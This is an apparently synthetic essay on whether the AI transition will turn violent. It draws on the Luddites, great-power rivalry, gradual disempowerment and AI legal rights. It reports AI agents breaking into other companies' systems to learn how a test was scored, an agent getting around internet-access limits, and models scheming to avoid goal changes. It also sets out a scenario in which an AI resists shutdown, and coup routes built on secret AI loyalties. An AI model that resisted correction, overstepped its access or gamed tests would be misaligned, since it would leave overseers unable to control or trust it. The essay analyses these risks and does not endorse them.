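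The United States and China have mainly used trade restrictions against each other. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. In the bargaining model, a state that slows a rival's rise has less reason to attack it, but the rival may decide to fight before the restrictions weaken it. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after the United States had cut off most of its oil. Withholding chips is less dangerous than withholding oil, because China's forces can fight without the newest chips and Chinese firms can make simpler versions.

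The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the American government was behind it, much as Petrov had to decide whether five missiles were real. A quick explanation from Washington might have helped, but only if Beijing believed it. It also might not have been quick, since OpenAI itself took about a week to work out what had happened.

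In the United States, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No one can enforce it in court, so it has the same weakness as the mill owners' imaginary pensions. A company that falls behind its competitors will be tempted to break its promise just when keeping it matters most. Formosa Deportiva notes that the companies had been among those asking for binding rules.

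### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

By September 2026 some of the laboratories' own leaders were asking for something similar. Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Mark Zuckerberg, however,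 implied that the industry didn't need a slowdown, and Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The effect of these calls on the risk of violence is hard to predict. They can persuade frightened people that someone in charge is listening. But when the head of a company says its technology may be extremely dangerous and the company keeps building it, some listeners may conclude that peaceful persuasion has failed.

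### Luddites or populists?

The journalist Brian Merchant compares today's opponents of technology companies with the Luddites in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). In his account, the Luddites objected to how owners used machines against workers and were not afraid of progress. The comparison fits the screenwriters quite well, because they wanted to control how studios used AI, not to abolish it. It fits the data-centre campaigns badly, because residents who object to higher electricity bills are defending their homes, not their trades.

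The Luddites' methods would also be much harder to use against AI. A crowd in Nottinghamshire could put a hosier out of business by smashing 60 frames in a night, but damaging one data centre would barely affect a model, because the company can run copies elsewhere. The nearest thing to machine-breaking has been the burning of driverless cars, by a crowd in San Francisco in 2024 and during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in 2025. Neither crowd seems to have consisted of drivers who had lost their work.

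When attackers can't reach the machines, they may go after people instead. In 1812 Yorkshire croppers shot William Horsfall soon after failing to break into a defended mill, and in April 2026 both attackers went to someone's home. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to be too reassured by the lack of broken machines.

The American populists of the late nineteenth century are a better match for the data-centre campaigns. Farmers in the Midwest and South depended on railways whose prices they couldn't control. They pressed state legislatures to limit what railways could charge, and in 1892 their new People's Party, which wanted the government to own the railways, won more than a million votes for president. Opponents of data centres similarly complain that large companies burden people far from where the profits go, and the World Journal describes data centres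 as an issue that crossed party lines in the 2026 midterm elections. The comparison explains much less about people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, because lower prices could satisfy the farmers but wouldn't address that fear.

### Compared with 1811 and 1830

The violence so far is tiny compared with the Luddite or Swing riots. The British government sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites. The Swing riots involved about 3,000 incidents in a country of roughly 14 million people, equivalent to more than 70,000 in the United States today. CNN found about 70 alleged threats, intimidation cases and planned attacks. Its investigation covered only some police forces, but missed cases could not plausibly account for so large a difference.

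This early calm proves little, because the earlier violence took decades to begin. ChatGPT came out four years ago. The Swing riots began more than forty years after Andrew Meikle invented his threshing machine, and Luther challenged the Church more than sixty years after Gutenberg began to print.

Four years is also too short to reveal much about the risk. Even if the chance of a large violent outbreak were 10% a year, four years would still pass without one about two times in three.

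AI has not yet taken work from most workers the way the threshing machine took it from farm labourers, and until it does, we can't know how people would respond. The major outbreaks of machine-breaking came during slumps, so the first real test may be a recession in which companies lay people off and use AI to avoid hiring them back.

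## How far can earlier transitions predict this one?

Anyone who forecasts from history has to decide which past cases resemble the new one, and sensible people can choose differently. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). An insurer estimating whether a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption will live to sixty-one could use the survival rate for Englishmen of fifty or the rate for people with consumption, and would get very different answers.

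An insurer estimating how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live can look at records of similar men. Forecasters can't do the same for AI, because the more closely they require past transitions to match it, the fewer cases remain. They have to rely on broad classes of transitions, which give conflicting predictions.

| Kind of case | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
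| New general-purpose technologies in industrial countries | riots and strikes, but no civil war over the machines | mostly peaceful |
| A rising power threatening a ruling one, since about 1500 | 12 wars in 16 cases | war more likely than not |
| Rising and ruling powers since 1950, on a longer list of 30 cases from the same project | war in one case out of seven | probably no war |
| Societies with modern weapons facing societies without them, 1800–1914 | conquest of most of Africa and much of Asia | conquest of weaker countries |

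AI could reasonably go in any of these rows. Makrehchi compares it with nuclear technology for its risks, with the industrial revolution for its effect on work, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity. Averaging the rows would be a mistake, because they concern different kinds of violence. For example, AI could cause no unrest in American offices and still help to start a war with China.

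### What the record leaves out

The cases people remember are a biased sample. Most people have heard of the steam locomotive, but few remember the atmospheric railway, which moved trains through Devon by air pressure for about a year in the 1840s before its owners gave up. Someone who knows only the successes will overestimate how often a promising invention transforms the world. People also remember violent transitions more readily, which is why the Luddites are better known than the telephone operators, whose replacement by automatic exchanges was peaceful.

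Survivorship bias can make the very worst outcomes look less likely than they are. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Survivors will therefore always find a record without human extinction, whether the risk was low or they were lucky.

People also find the past more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some readers that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, then asked how likely each result had seemed beforehand. Readers gave a higher probability to whichever result they had been told. The same bias can make it seem now that the Cold War was bound to end without a direct war between the superpowers.

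Whether an earlier transition went well also depends on whose lives we judge it by. A Lancashire weaver who was twenty in 1790 would have been about seventy before British wages began to keep pace with output. His great-grandchildren were much better off, and their generation wrote the histories. They could truthfully call the industrial revolution a success, but their judgment is a poor guide to how people behave during such a change, because higher wages for later generations didn't help a weaver who was hungry at the time.

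### The wrong war

Choosing the wrong precedent can cost lives. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. They often mentioned Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, but Khong found that the Korean War influenced them most. The United States had stopped a communist invasion from the north in Korea, so it seemed able to do so again in Vietnam. But China had joined the Korean War when American troops advanced towards its border, so invading North Vietnam seemed too dangerous. President Lyndon Johnson chose to increase bombing and troops gradually, which fitted both lessons.

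But South Korea had faced an army crossing a border, whereas South Vietnam was also fighting guerrillas who had support in its own villages. George Ball, a senior State Department official, thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but Johnson didn't take his advice. Khong thinks the officials did reason from their precedents, rather than using them only to justify a decision they had already made. They chose cases that looked similar on the surface, then kept relying on them despite contrary evidence.

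In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, recommended listing how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before drawing a lesson from it. They applied this to the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier had died at an army base in New Jersey, and officials thought of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A list of differences would have included that the virus hadn't spread beyond the base.

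The test doesn't help someone who has already made up his mind. In June 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared America's position in Vietnam with France's, listed the differences, and concluded that the French defeat was a poor guide. Many of the differences were real, but the Americans lost too. A difference matters only if it changes whatever caused the earlier result. For example, AI is software, while a threshing machine was wood and iron. That difference affects whether a crowd can smash the technology, but not whether a displaced worker loses his wages.

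### Forecasts that rest on a view of history

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI Is Like...* (2023) and warned that analogies can shape policy before anyone has examined them. People will favor safety standards if they think of AI as a product, or arms control if they think of it as a weapon.

Forecasts of AI's progress also depend on history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The paper argues that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about three broader questions: whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent, how far back to look for trends, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

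Both camps have extrapolated badly. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal output doubled to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a sceptic, fitted an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens, to early figures for internet use. He expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

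Exponential growth and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until late. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 it would reach 31, so five years of data wouldn't show which curve it was following. After ten years the figures would be 1,024 and 506.

Fisher and Severini conclude that many of these questions may never be fully answered. That goes a little too far, since tests over the past two years have settled some doubts about what AI can do, though not about how quickly it will change the economy. More usefully, they warn that governments and companies that think artificial general intelligence is inevitable will race to build it first, and that this race may make it inevitable.

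People can also use history to imagine a wider range of futures, rather than to predict one. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants, who included business leaders and two former members of Congress, started from a future they would like and worked out how the world might get there, a method called backcasting. One group imagined a 2045 in which billions of people made decisions together through an AI system, and the other a 2045 in which people with AI implants lived in harmony with people without them. The participants then heard about three historical cases, on machines that displaced workers, the economic effects of electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century, and revised their paths.

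The participants sensibly objected to the first scenario, in which the world economy grew twentyfold by 2045. That would take about 15% growth a year, and they pointed out that new technology doesn't always raise productivity. They made this point in the morning, before the historians spoke, but they had received the case studies in advance, so nobody can tell how much the history helped. Lempert and colleagues say a future workshop should be designed to measure this. The exercise also assumed a good outcome and left out catastrophic risks, so it can't help much with estimating the chance of violence.

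### The optimists' case

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) takes the past as a sign that technology makes lives better. This is hard to dispute over the long run. Around 1800, about four in ten of the world's children died before age five, and now fewer than one in twenty do.

Predictions of mass unemployment have also repeatedly been wrong. *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that a group of activists and academics sent to President Johnson in 1964, warned that automation would soon leave millions of people without work. By 1970, about nine million more Americans had jobs than in 1964.

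Prosperity probably helps keep the peace too, because people with comfortable lives have more to lose by fighting. Rich democracies have had very few civil wars. But the gains from earlier technologies weren't automatic. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that most inventions did both good and harm, and that how governments responded was crucial to limiting the harm.

Optimists can also fairly say that people in every age have thought their own technology was the exception. Anyone who thinks AI is an exception should therefore explain which of the causes of earlier outcomes AI changes.

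### Workers with nowhere to go

Hand spinners could become weavers, and farm labourers near a factory town could look for work there. AI might remove this option of moving to other work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do something harder. A person using a calculator still had to know which sum to do, but AI systems can increasingly work that out as well as do the sum.

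They expect the problem to reinforce itself. Students have less reason to spend seven years learning a profession that may soon disappear, and firms have less reason to train them. The supply of skilled people then shrinks, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

In the past, new kinds of work have replaced old ones. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940. But employers hired people for those jobs because people were the best or cheapest way to do the new tasks, and AI might be able to learn a new task as soon as anyone thinks of it.

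A better reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to argue that human labour may keep its value for longer than many expect. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either produce £1,000 worth of drug research or inspect ten houses. Each inspection means giving up £100 worth of research. If a person will inspect a house for £30, it makes sense to hire the person and keep the AI on research.

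This shows that people would have something to sell, but not that they could live on the earnings. If AI became so plentiful that an hour of its time was worth only £100, an inspection by AI would cost £10, and nobody would pay a person more than that. Matthew Lowenstein, who presented a paper on the obsolescence of the horse at the Hoover Institution, doubts that either trade or competition between superintelligent AIs would protect people. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work often earned less than their oats cost. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

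The comparison between workers and horses is limited because people can own shares, vote for pensions and riot. If jobs run out, people's incomes will depend on who owns the AI and what governments do with the taxes. Violence would then be a danger less because people had no work than because they had no other claim on the wealth, so the worry about jobs is also a worry about who holds power.

### Rulers who need nobody

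Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep governments and economies working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other, which is easy to overlook, is that a state needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it has reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of that work, the second kind of influence would fade and the first would weaken with it. They call the result gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence that could happen without machines plotting against people or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

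Oil states may be a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would similarly have less reason to listen to voters. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, so a shift from relying on workers' income to relying on AI companies would be a very large change.

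Soldiers matter even more for peace, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A machine might not refuse such an order. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict protests and shut them down before they grow. That would remove the threat that, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, persuaded the rich to share the vote.

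A small group might not wait for a gradual change. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), describe three ways in which AI could help such a group take over a country, even an established democracy:

- A head of state or company replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him alone.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army and government then adopt without knowing.
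- A few people at a leading laboratory keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup, hack their opponents or design weapons.

They want laboratories and governments to forbid these uses, check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong adds that the plotters might not stay in charge, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time.

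There are good replies to the slower version of this argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Existing institutions seem to matter a lot, which is encouraging for countries that already have strong ones. But even an oil state needs people to run its police and army, so these cases don't show what happens when a government doesn't need them.

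Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, economic power brings political influence and then more economic power, while the public remains mostly passive. He also doubts that the same process would occur everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and welfare systems. He argues that none of this is inevitable, citing the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

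That is a fair criticism of a forecast in which nothing goes right, but it is less reassuring about peace, because Jedlička's alternative to quiet decline is open conflict. Kulveit and colleagues think a country could lose its democracy while its economy grew and crime fell. Such a transition would count as peaceful if nobody were shot or jailed. They think it could still end in human extinction, and they admit nobody has a concrete plan to prevent it.

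### Change faster than reform

Parliaments, unions and insurance schemes took decades to adapt to factories, and they may have less time to adapt to AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Slow reform therefore encourages employers to replace workers with AI.

Late reform is also harder because early choices tend to stick. Jedlička gives the example of railways in the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. It took the North's victory to speed the adoption of a standard one. If governments put off decisions about AI, a few companies may make them first.

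Governments can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 Britain promised to pay most of the wages of furloughed workers, and by May the scheme covered nearly nine million jobs. A government could pay people displaced by AI almost as fast, if it could raise the money. It couldn't build new schools or rewrite its labour law that quickly, and the emergency payments would have to continue for years.

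Speed could also make some kinds of violence less likely. Rebels need time to find each other, agree on an enemy and build trust, so a quick change might leave the losers angry but unorganised. But speed is more dangerous between states, because a rising country has less time to placate a worried rival with concessions.

### A machine with a side of its own

Looms didn't take sides in the Luddite revolts, and bombs didn't choose their targets. If AI systems can pursue goals of their own, they could become a party to a conflict, and the history of earlier machines offers little evidence about that possibility.

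The nearest precedents involve people. Rulers in medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys from distant countries and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks, partly because they had no local ties and so seemed likely to be loyal. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power, which they held until 1517. AI may lack the Mamluks' human ambitions, but the case shows the risk of depending on a capable armed force whose aims you have misjudged.

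Salib and Goldstein think that violent conflict between people and AI would be likely by default if AI systems had three features:

1. Their goals conflict with people's, at least in part.
2. They can reason strategically about what people will do.
3. They are moderately powerful, though not necessarily all-powerful.

An AI and its owner could come into conflict even if nobody is malicious and the AI isn't conscious. Suppose a company owns an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals and could replace it with one that shares 80%. The company will want to switch the first one off or retrain it. The AI can't achieve its goals if that happens, so it has reason to resist. Its resistance frightens the company and then the government, and both try harder to shut it down.

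There is some evidence for parts of it. In laboratory tests, AI models have schemed and tried to avoid having their goals changed, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how a test was scored. But a model that resists retraining in an experiment is still far from being able to defeat an army.

Surveys of experts don't settle the matter. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers gave, on average, about a 19% chance that we will lose control of AI and that this will lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Fisher and Severini point out that people who think a question is silly are less likely to answer it, though they were discussing an earlier survey.

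### Would legal rights make peace pay?

The table shows the situation as a game, with made-up numbers. In each cell, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. People therefore do better by attacking in either case. The AI is in the same position, so both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the peace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein think that present law creates one between people and advanced AI because it treats the AI purely as property.

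Several obvious solutions don't work. Threatening to punish an AI has little effect if it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off would give it something to lose, but people couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, but they don't think AI needs the vote. The rights they propose would let people and AI make many small deals. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off.

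Suppose that years of such trade were worth another 4 to each side. Lasting peace would then be worth 7, while attacking a peaceful partner would still bring only 5. Neither side would have a reason to attack as long as it expected the other to keep the peace. But if either side expected an attack, it would still do better to attack too, because it would get 1 instead of 0.

Rights would also give lawmakers a way to discourage AIs from committing fraud or violence, because an AI that owned property could be fined. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its wealth to gain power, but they expect the benefits of trade to outweigh this danger.

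The proposal depends on trade staying valuable to both sides. If AI became strong enough to win easily, it might gain 8 from attacking instead of 5, which is more than the 7 it would gain from trade. If Lowenstein is right about horses, people would also have less and less to offer. Trade hasn't always kept the peace between countries. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's most important trading partners.

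Legal rights also protect people only as long as the stronger side obeys the courts. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later the American army drove the Cherokee west anyway, and perhaps 4,000 of them died. People who gave AI legal rights would be hoping that it would keep respecting their rights once they could no longer enforce them.
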